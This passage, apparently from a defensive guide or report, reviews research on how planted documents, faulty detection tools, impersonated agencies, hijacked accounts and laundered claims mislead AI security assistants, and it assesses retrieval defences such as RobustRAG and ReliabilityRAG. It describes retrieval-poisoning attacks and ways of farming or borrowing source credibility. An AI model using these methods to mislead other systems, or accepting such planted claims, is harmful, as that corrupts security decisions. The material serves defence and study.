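Requiring separate support for a claim works only if the assistant can find either that support or evidence against the claim. For a new threat, neither may exist. Experiments from 2026 show how much this matters for both planted documents and faulty detection tools.

### False claims that agents could not refute

*Poisoned Playbooks* tests AI agents that solve hacking exercises and analyse software flaws with the help of 8,651 security write-ups. The researchers added plausible write-ups that were each built around a false technical claim and took 30 to 60 minutes to write. They counted a claim as adopted if the agent's plan depended on something that appeared only in the planted text.

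The researchers used 11 exercises from a Korean site, which have little English documentation, and 11 real flaws. They ran most tests with two generations of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and repeated some with GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They sorted the false claims into three levels by what an agent could check them against.

| Level of claim | What could refute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
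| Checkable in local files | Source code, settings or other material the agent has | Agents rejected it once they examined the evidence |
| Checkable from the model's knowledge | Facts the model learned in training | Newer models rejected some claims that older ones adopted |
| Checkable only by running the system | How the software behaves in use | Agents adopted it, whatever the model |

In the workstation case, the logs could refute a false claim about whether the contact took place, but neither the logs nor the model's training could refute a false claim about who controls the server.

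On the real flaws, Opus 4.6 adopted none of the false claims about three well-documented ones, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a logging library. It adopted all seven false claims about flaws that became public after its training data ended. An earlier model adopted the false claim about the remaining flaw, in the database Redis, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specific knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts.

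The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers assigned the levels partly based on which claims the agents had adopted. The sample is also only seven flaws, and if the true adoption rate were 65%, all seven would still be adopted about 5% of the time.

None of the agents inspected the exact version of a component or ran it to see what happened, either, even though some of the tests gave them tools. A claim that is "checkable only by running the system" can therefore still be checked. A designer might gain more by making the assistant run such a check than by asking it to consult another web page.

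### Verifying and retrieving more

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to instruct the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not. On five exercises with claims at the hardest level, adoption of the claims fell from 100% to about 0%. The agents marked the claims as unverified and returned to plans based on the source code.

That worked because there was source code to go back to. If an agent has no other evidence, the instruction can make it more cautious but can't supply the right answer. The researchers give figures for this remedy only on the exercises, not on the seven recent flaws, where evidence was scarcer.

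Caution is more useful to a defender than to an agent trying to break in. An assistant that marks the blog post in the workstation case "unverified" correctly keeps the alert open, whereas an attacking agent that marks everything "unverified" has failed at its task.

The second remedy, retrieving several documents and comparing them, made the agent much less likely to adopt incorrect claims when one of the documents was correct. When none was, the agent only became more uncertain or found more versions of the same weak evidence. If a plan depends on one claim the agent can't check, the researchers recommend that the agent present the plan as provisional, then look for more evidence or ask a person.

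Good evidence can take time to appear, as it did for React2Shell, one of the seven recent flaws. This flaw in software for building websites became public on 3 December 2025. In *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, Baines reviewed the attack code that people then published on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The first wave was almost entirely useless and AI-generated, and a working example appeared only the next afternoon.

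By noon on 10 December, the reviewers had approved 128 of these projects and blocked 127. If an assistant had picked three of the 255 at random, at least two would have been blocked projects about half the time, so a majority vote among them would have been no better than a coin toss. Baines works for VulnCheck, which sells this kind of review, but the projects are public.

### When a company's own tools disagree

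A company can also look for corroboration in its own detection tools. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when some of those tools are wrong.

The test used network traffic recorded in a laboratory in 2017, with corrected labels. Each connection was harmless or one of five kinds of attack. Four detectors gave a verdict and a confidence for each connection. Two were almost always right, a simple rule-based detector was right 99% of the time, and one that flagged anything unusual was right 81% of the time.

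Zhang then had up to three detectors report the same wrong verdict, calling an attack harmless or harmless traffic an attack. In some runs the same detectors were wrong throughout, and in others the faulty detectors changed from one connection to the next. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, with a range where the two kinds of run differed. Abstaining and leaving the case to a person counted as an error.

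| Method | No wrong detectors | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unaided | 100 | 64–72 | 29–34 | 7–8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unaided | 97 | 50–54 | 16–21 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 100 | 71–72 | 28–31 | 0 |
| Vote weighted by past accuracy | 100 | 98 | 53–55 | 7 |
| Dawid–Skene estimate | 100 | 87–100 | 45–84 | 0 |
| Fixed rule with a raw-data check | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80–83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the check | 100 | 100 | 91–92 | 87–88 |
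| Llama 3.1 8B with the check | 100 | 100 | 89–90 | 84 |

The unaided models did about as badly as a simple vote, or worse. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each source's reliability from how often the sources agree, did better than both when one or two detectors were faulty. But when three detectors gave the same wrong verdict, every method that relied only on the detectors failed.

### Confident errors made models give up

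Zhang also varied the confidence that a single wrong detector reported. Higher confidence made the models abstain rather than accept the wrong verdict, which they adopted in at most 9% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1% of connections when the wrong detector reported 50% confidence and on 13% when it reported 99%. It abstained on 25% to 34% when the wrong detector reported the near-certain values it normally gave for correct verdicts. A version of the model with twice as many parameters abstained more.

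The models' written explanations suggest why. When unaided models abstained, 94% of the explanations cited conflict between the tools, even when three of the four agreed. When the models adopted the wrong verdict, 95% cited the number of tools that agreed on it. A single dissenting tool has too little support for the model to adopt its verdict, but if it reports high confidence, the model treats the conflict as serious enough to abstain.

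Abstaining is safer than closing the alert, but it takes up people's time. On 300 connections where the honest detectors disagreed, a vote weighted by past accuracy was right at least 99% of the time, while Llama abstained on 63% of them. Zhang estimates that an unaided model could send people about 2,400 easily resolved cases for each day of such traffic. An attacker who controlled one tool could therefore slow an investigation without convincing the model of anything.

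### Testing the tools' verdicts against raw data

The best methods in the table compare the raw measurements of each connection with labelled examples of each kind of traffic. The score for a verdict is

score = distance to the nearest example of any other kind / distance to the nearest example of this kind

If a connection lies 2 units from the nearest known port scan and 6 units from the nearest example of anything else, the verdict "port scan" scores 6 ÷ 2 = 3. A score above 1 supports the verdict. The faulty detectors can't change the score because the calculation doesn't use their output.

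The software first takes a vote in which every detector counts equally, regardless of confidence. It examines the case more closely if more than one detector disagrees with the winning verdict or if the raw data point to a different one. In one version, a fixed rule then chooses whichever of the two leading verdicts has the higher score, or abstains if neither scores above 1. In the other, a language model decides after reading the detectors' outputs and the scores.

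The rule matched or beat the models unless three detectors were wrong. When two were wrong, the models abstained on 5% to 8% of cases that the rule got right. The models also sometimes misread the scores. In an earlier version of the method, they adopted the false verdict in 307 cases where the raw data supported the true one, and in 88% of these they cited the check as support for the false verdict. Stating the result in words instead of numbers raised accuracy to at least 94%, but Zhang devised that wording after seeing the failures and treats the gain as a hypothesis.

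That earlier version also weighted the detectors by their estimated reliability, which made it worse. Two detectors that gave the same wrong verdicts throughout a run got near-perfect reliability estimates because they agreed with each other. The weighted vote then looked decisive, so only 58% of cases went to the raw-data check. The true verdict was one of the two candidates in only 60% of cases. With equal weights, every case went to the check and the true verdict was a candidate 99.5% of the time. Removing the weights raised the fixed rule's accuracy from 77% to 100%.

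Weighting votes by past accuracy is still useful. With one wrong detector, the weighted vote was right 98% of the time, compared with about 71% for the plain vote. This suggests that an assistant reading graded reports can use a good grade to decide what to believe for now, but should keep poorly graded claims on its list to check.

### When the check is also wrong

In these tests, the raw data alone gave the right verdict every time, which makes any method that uses them look better than it is. Zhang therefore deliberately mislabelled between 5% and 30% of the reference examples, which cut the check's accuracy to between 90% and 59%.

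When at most one of the four detectors was wrong, a model that used the check to test their verdicts was about as inaccurate as the check itself, and sometimes overruled four correct detectors. Counting the check as a fifth vote was much more accurate, at 98% or more. When three detectors were wrong, the model was right 52% to 81% of the time, compared with 7% to 27% for the five-way vote.

A security team rarely knows how many of its tools are wrong, so it can't choose between the designs on that basis. It can, however, measure how often the check is right on cases that people have already resolved. The fixed rule also fails more safely. When the check was wrong, the rule abstained about nine times in ten, while Qwen nearly always adopted the wrong result.

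The models in this study have at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may weigh evidence better. The check also depends on data that the attacker has not influenced. In the workstation case, it would rely on the record of which program contacted the address, which an intruder who controls the workstation might be able to falsify. A record kept on separate network equipment would be safer, though it may not identify the program.

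### Answering from each source separately

Another way to limit a planted document's influence is to process the retrieved passages in separate groups. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach as RobustRAG, which asks the model for an answer from each group alone and then combines the answers. In one version, it counts the keywords in the separate answers, keeps the common ones and has the model write a final answer from those, without the passages.

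A planted passage can affect only its own group, so the researchers could prove that some answers would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. On questions about recent news, the system answered 71% correctly without an attack, and the researchers could guarantee correct answers to 38% under attack. Most of the tests used one malicious passage in ten, and the models are now very old.

The guarantee holds only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. In the workstation case they don't, so answering from each source separately would produce the same misleading two-to-one vote as counting opinions.

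*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, uses information about how reliable each document is. The software gets a separate answer from each document and uses a small model to find answers that contradict each other. It then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers are all compatible. If two sets are the same size, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents.

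Reliability only breaks ties, so the investigation would still reach the wrong conclusion in the workstation case. The blog post and the feed entry form a set of two, which beats the advisory's set of one. If the company has traced the feed entry to the blog and merged the two, the sets are the same size and the advisory wins because it is more reliable.

Shen and colleagues also report that RobustRAG reduces quality even without an attack. When GPT-4o mini wrote short biographies, RobustRAG scored 61 out of 100, compared with 80 for their method and 81 for an undefended system. RobustRAG also failed faster as the number of corrupted documents grew.

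Most newer methods still need a majority of the text to be clean, meaning not planted by an attacker. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of passages and needs more than half of the combinations to be clean, which is stricter than needing more than half of the passages to be clean. Ten passages make 45 pairs. If two passages are planted, 28 pairs are clean, but if three are planted, only 21 are, which is less than half.

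*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs each document through a separate model, measures how the document changes that model's internal state, and discards the outliers. Attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time when one or two documents in ten were planted, but with four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. Even without an attack, the filter lowered one model's accuracy on a standard set of questions from 86% to 72%.

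*GuardRAG* (2026) takes the opposite approach and treats suspiciously similar documents as a sign of an attack. This could catch the blog post and its copy. But it works poorly when only a few planted documents turn up, and it can mistake honest agreement for coordination. For example, if several vendors quoted the response team's advisory, it might treat their reports as a coordinated attack.

*Cordon-MAS* (2026) addresses another weakness of RobustRAG, whose model still reads the raw text of planted passages. Cordon-MAS converts the text into structured claims before any agent can act on it. That should make hidden instructions harder to use, but a planted claim such as "this address belongs to an update service" already fits that format and would probably pass through unchanged.

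These defences are hard to compare. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with and without planted text, and with and without each defence. Some defences stopped attacks on some questions but led to the attacker's answer on others, and the ranking of the defences changed with the measure. A team should therefore test its own questions under the same conditions and count the errors each defence adds.

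### What happens in alert investigations

An assistant that passes a test with planted documents may still gather too little evidence in ordinary work. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 alerts replayed from a four-day attack scenario, and the agents had to search a live log system for evidence. It compared five approaches, including one with an explicit verification step, and every approach missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack.

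Results improved when a separate judge weighed the proposed decision against a challenge to it. The judge could also request another search when evidence was missing. Similarly, in the hacking exercises, checking a claim helped only if there was something to check it against.

Agents can also fail to use available evidence. *APTInvestBench* (2026) contains 370 investigations based on 56 reconstructed attacks and 16.4 million log records. The researchers varied which logs the agents could see, and recorded separately whether the evidence was in the logs, whether the agent's searches found it and whether the final report cited it. In one comparison, every agent framework cited less of the same evidence when the surrounding logs changed. Software that enforces a corroboration rule by counting citations could therefore reject a conclusion that the logs support.

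Published results from assistants in daily use are harder to find. Elastic reports that the verdicts of the AI triage assistant in its own security operations centre matched its analysts' in about 60% of cases, and that analysts had stopped reading the assistant's summaries. Agreement rose to 92% after the company gave the same model more context, including the written guide for each detection rule, details about the user and the outcomes of similar cases from the past 30 days.

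Much of that gain may be real, because the guides and the user details come from outside the model. But the measure compares the assistant's verdict with the reason an analyst gives for closing the case. The analyst sees the verdict first and can accept it and close the case with one click. If analysts came to trust the assistant and checked less, agreement would rise even if accuracy did not.

Past case outcomes add to this problem because the assistant is instructed to treat analysts' closing reasons as the truth. A wrong verdict that an analyst accepts therefore counts as evidence in the next similar case.

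A company could test for this by hiding the verdict from analysts in a random 5% of cases. With 1,000 cases a month, analysts would decide 50 independently. Suppose they agreed with the assistant in 92% of the cases where they saw its verdict, but in only 38 of the 50 where they didn't, or 76%. The gap would suggest that analysts were often following the assistant instead of checking it.

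## How can a good grade be forged or borrowed?

The rules described so far work only if each letter belongs to the source that made the claim. An attacker can impersonate a B-rated source or take over its account. A patient attacker can build a good record and then abuse it. An attacker can also get a better-graded source to repeat a weak claim.

### Impersonating a trusted body

In March 2026, attackers posing as CERT-UA, Ukraine's national response team, emailed government agencies, medical centres, financial companies and software developers. The emails warned of a large Russian cyberattack and urged recipients to install protective software that was really a remote access tool. According to The Record's *Pro-Russian hackers pose as Ukraine's cyber agency to target government, businesses*, CERT-UA found only a few infections, mostly on personal devices of staff at educational institutions.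 A group called CyberSerp claimed more than 200,000 infections, which CERT-UA did not confirm.

The attackers also built a copy of the agency's website at a similar address. Security Affairs' *Threat actor UAC-0255 impersonate CERT-UA to spread AGEWHEEZE malware via phishing* describes the copy as probably AI-generated, so a language model may well have helped make it.

Scammers have impersonated other national agencies too. In July 2026, New Zealand's NCSC warned of scam calls made in its name (*Scammers impersonating the NCSC*). Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, warned of emails that posed as the agency and offered a malicious antivirus program. There is no sign that a language model was involved in either case.

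An assistant that reads such a message also reads the agency's name, and models respond strongly to names. When Liao and Cao changed only the newspaper's name on the same articles, a model's log-odds that the source was credible ranged from +6.32 for the *New York Times* (a probability of over 99%) to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer* (about 1%). Some of that difference is reasonable because the question was about the source, but the name also had about 1.8 times as much effect as the quality of the article's evidence.

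The grade should therefore depend on how a document arrived, not on a name in its text. A company can reserve the response team's B grade for files that its own software downloads from an address the team has confirmed, or that carry the team's digital signature. An email that only mentions the team would start at F.

Email systems use three checks to catch forged senders. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, DKIM adds a signature made with the domain's key, and DMARC checks that the domain that passed is the one in the visible "From" line. A lookalike domain can pass all three, because the attacker owns it and can set them up correctly. The checks confirm only the domain, so the company still needs its own list of which domains belong to whom, and the sender's domain has to match the list exactly.

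### Taking over a real account or website

These checks also don't catch an attacker who controls the genuine account. SC Media's *PhantomEnigma campaign hijacks Brazilian government websites for malware delivery* (2026) describes a campaign that took over more than 20 Brazilian government websites. The attackers often sent emails from compromised mailboxes, and those messages passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC because they came from the domains they named.

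A rule to trust every government address would have accepted those websites. Jia and colleagues, who designed AuthRank, suggest that future work add an author's social following and a site's domain ending to the AuthRank score. Both might help against an unknown blogger, but an attacker who takes over an official account or website also gets its followers or domain.

Several official channels have published invented emergencies.

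- In April 2025, the Czech prime minister's X account announced a Russian attack on Czech soldiers. The Record's *Czech prime minister says his X account was hacked 'from abroad'* quotes him as saying that the account had two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password.
- In June 2026, Brazil's civil defence system sent alerts about an alien invasion to seven cities, according to International Business Times UK's *Alien Invasion Phone Alert Hoax Exposes Emergency System Hack* (2026).
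- During the 2026 World Cup, the Sacramento Fire Department's X account reported a terrorist attack near a stadium in Santa Clara, with a 42-second video of burning buildings. The post was up for several seconds. It was the account's second hijacking in two months, as Malhotra (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack Calif. FD's X account with fake terror attack post*.

Nothing in the published accounts of these three cases or the Brazilian websites points to a language model. A stolen login was probably enough.

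The first defence is to grade each channel separately. The Sacramento department may deserve an A for reports of fires in its own city, but its X account deserves much less after two hijackings. Before serious actions, the assistant should also check the claim on another channel that the organisation runs under a different login. The department's website or telephone line should confirm a genuine X post. Confirmation makes a hijacking less likely, but it isn't independent corroboration because both channels belong to the same organisation.

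The assistant should also fetch a document again just before acting on it, because software that collected the Sacramento post during those few seconds would otherwise keep it indefinitely. A missing post is only a warning sign, since an attacker who controls an account can also delete honest posts.

### Regrading after an incident

When a source reports that its account was taken over, the company has to decide which of the source's earlier claims to doubt. Suppose a response team discovers on 20 May that an intruder has access to its publishing account. The team's records show that the account was clean on 2 May, and it regains control on 21 May. Everything published there from 2 to 21 May should drop to F until the team confirms it. Starting from 20 May would miss anything the intruder published before the team noticed.

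Claims from before 2 May can keep their grades. The company should also review any alert closed because of a doubtful claim. It should restore the reliability letter once the team has explained how the intruder got in and fixed the weakness. The second Sacramento hijacking suggests that a password change alone is a weak reason to restore it.

A company can sometimes notice that a source has been taken over before the source does. Suppose a feed normally marks 2% of its entries as harmless, or about four in a batch of 200, and one morning it marks 30. The software could hold the whole batch in the mention tier until a person has looked at it. A claim outside a source's usual subject is another warning sign, such as a Sacramento department reporting an attack in Santa Clara.

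Watching for unusual changes in a source's publishing will miss an intruder who alters a single entry. It will also raise false alarms in a real crisis, when honest sources publish more than usual and on unfamiliar subjects. The software should therefore stop the assistant from acting automatically on flagged claims, but still show them to the analyst.

### Building a record in order to abuse it

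An attacker can also earn a good grade. Suppose an attacker joins the community feed and copies in 190 well-known malicious addresses from public lists. All 190 entries are correct, so a simple accuracy record earns the attacker a B. The attacker then falsely describes another address as a harmless update service, and that report carries the B too.

Two changes make this harder. The company can count only claims that a source made before the answer was public, which would remove all 190. It can also keep separate records for "malicious" and "harmless" verdicts, so a source with 190 correct warnings would still get an F for its first harmless verdict. Neither change stops an attacker who is willing to give away real information for months, and both slow down honest newcomers.

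There seems to be no documented case of anyone doing this in threat intelligence. Jia and colleagues name "authority farming" as an attack on AuthRank but did not test it. Their formula shows how it could work. In the earlier example with four documents, the advisory scored 2.7 times as much as the blog post, because two vendor reports built on it. If two more posts appear that build only on the blog post, the collection has six documents, and the advisory and the blog post both score

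0.15/6 + 0.85 × (0.025 + 0.025) = 0.0675

The two new posts have brought an anonymous blog level with a national response team.

False documents can also gain support by including true statements. Jia and colleagues noticed that their software sometimes linked clean documents to malicious ones, largely because the malicious ones also contained correct facts. They suggest deriving all authority from a small set of verified authors, or requiring several authors to agree. The first option looks stronger because one person can write under several names, but it gives even less weight to a first report from a stranger.

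### How false reports gain better sources

In laundering, the trusted source repeats the claim itself, so the attacker needs no stolen account. In June 2026, someone filed two invented data breach notices with the state of Maine, which published such notices on its website. CPO Magazine's *VRChat Data Breach Notice Posted to Maine Government Website* reports that one claimed a breach affecting 2.5 million users of VRChat, a social platform, and that several national media outlets covered it. The notice was on a genuine government page, so a reader who checked the web address would have found nothing wrong.

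The other notice claimed that a breach had affected 10 million users of the chat service Discord. SecurityWeek notes that Discord had disclosed a real incident the year before, involving the identity documents of about 70,000 people. That may have made the false figure easier to believe. The Office of the Maine Attorney General removed both notices, called them hoaxes and began to review its procedures. It is unclear whether a language model wrote them.

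Maine was a good source on whether a notice had arrived, but the claim of a breach came from whoever had filled in the form. That person gave the name and email address of a VRChat employee who did not exist, according to Bitdefender's *Maine forced to take down data breach portal after fake notices filed*. Calling the company on an independently found number would probably have exposed the hoax, but such calls would also delay honest notices.

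Language models clearly played a part in other cases. OECD's *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that at least six reputable outlets, including *Wired* and *Business Insider*, published and then retracted articles by "Margaux Blanchard", an AI-generated persona. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes models repeating a claim from a blog that a journalist had invented to see what would happen. Both summaries are AI-generated, so they are weak sources for the details.

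A model can also start the process by accident. In April 2026, CyberScoop described an unnamed company that a language model had falsely reported as the victim of a major breach. A reporter at a reputable outlet picked up the story and asked for comment. If the outlet had published it, an assistant would have found a well-rated source for a breach that never happened.

The planted blog post in Jia and colleagues' experiment borrowed credibility from VirusTotal, a well-known service, by correctly stating that none of its 98 scanning engines had flagged the attacker's domain. The same would be true of almost any domain that attackers have not used yet.

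### From an F to a B in the workstation case

In the workstation case, the community feed has already copied the blog post, and a security vendor might then include the feed entry in a weekly digest.

Suppose the company's software follows three careless rules. It gives every item the letter of whoever delivered it, accepts the sender's confidence number, and keeps the highest letter and the highest number when several items describe the same address. The feed gives all its entries a confidence of 80, which STIX maps to a 1, and the vendor gives the items in its digest a 70, which maps to a 2.

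| Step | What happens | Careless grade | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | A stranger makes the claim | F3 | F3 |
| Community feed | A member copies it | C1 | F3 |
| Vendor digest | The vendor repeats the feed entry | B2 | F3 |
| Combined record | The software keeps the best of each rating | B1 | F3 |

The software raised the blogger's F to a C by grading the feed instead, and then to a B by grading the vendor, but nobody ever checked the address. The final step did the most damage because it combined the vendor's letter with the feed's number to make a B1 that nobody had assigned. The national response team's advisory is only a B2, so an assistant that follows the highest grade would close the alert.

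The stricter rule for closing alerts would prevent this, because it requires two separate origins and an answer to the advisory. But the false B1 would still put the claim in the action tier, where it could support other decisions.

### Rules for relayed claims

The correct column follows the rule that a relayed claim keeps the grade of its original source. The relaying organisation's letter applies only to what that organisation observed or checked.

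An unreliable relay can also corrupt a good claim. If an anonymous forum quotes a government advisory, the forum may have changed the address or invented the quotation. The assistant should fetch the original and grade that. If it can't, it should put the claim in the lower of the two sources' tiers. Comparing tiers is easier than comparing letters, because F has no natural place on the scale from A to E.

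A relay may raise the grade only by adding evidence. If the vendor asks the printer's manufacturer and learns that the address belongs to the manufacturer's update service, the digest contains a new claim with a new origin, and the vendor's B rating can apply to its account of that conversation. The record should identify the new evidence and who obtained it, and the software should refuse the higher grade if it doesn't.

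The Objective scale in OpenCTI would help here. A response team that also passes on other people's reports can mark anything it has not verified as "Told", so readers can tell which claims the team vouches for. This only works if the sender is honest and careful, because readers can't tell the claims apart if everything is labeled "Witnessed".

Many digests do not identify their sources. Grading every unattributed item F would be too harsh on vendors that protect confidential informants. The company could ask the vendor whether it confirmed the item itself, and raise the grade if the vendor says yes.

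A cap on each account's confidence limits the damage when these rules fail, but OpenCTI applies the highest cap among an account's groups. An account in one group capped at 50 and another capped at 90 gets 90, unless an administrator sets a cap on the account itself. An account with the administrator's "Bypass" permission always gets 100. A team should therefore check the effective cap of every import account.

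### What a signature proves

A digital signature protects a claim from undetected changes as other people pass it on. The sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the document and transforms it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the document, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text.

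The signature should cover the grade, the date and the original source as well as the claim, or a relay could alter them unnoticed. Ordinary processing can also break a signature. For example, EclecticIQ's platform exports a confidence of 70 as 85, which would break the signature on the whole object. A relay can avoid this by passing on the signed original unchanged and adding its own assessment in a signed note.

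A signature does not show that the claim is true. Suppose the response team is right 90% of the time, and there is a 20% chance that a message in its name is a forgery with a false claim. The chance that the message is true is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 72%

If a signature almost rules out forgery, this rises to nearly 90%. It can't go higher because the team itself makes the remaining errors. A better number on the Admiralty scale requires evidence about the address, which a signature doesn't provide.

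For example, in August 2026 a US Justice Department press release about a Chinese hacking group listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA and others among the group's victims. Two days later, the department changed "victims" to "targets". Vicens and Satter (2026) report in *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* that the FBI affidavit behind the release had made clear that the hackers compromised only some of the agencies. A footnote explained that the attempt on NASA had failed because the agency had already patched its software. The error came from the department itself, and nothing suggests that a language model was involved.

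A signature on the first press release would still be valid today, and an assistant that had stored only that version would go on reporting a breach at NASA. An old advisory about an address that now belongs to someone else would also keep its valid signature, and an attacker could resend it to get a legitimate service blocked. Software that relies on signed reports therefore also has to check their dates and look for corrections or withdrawals.
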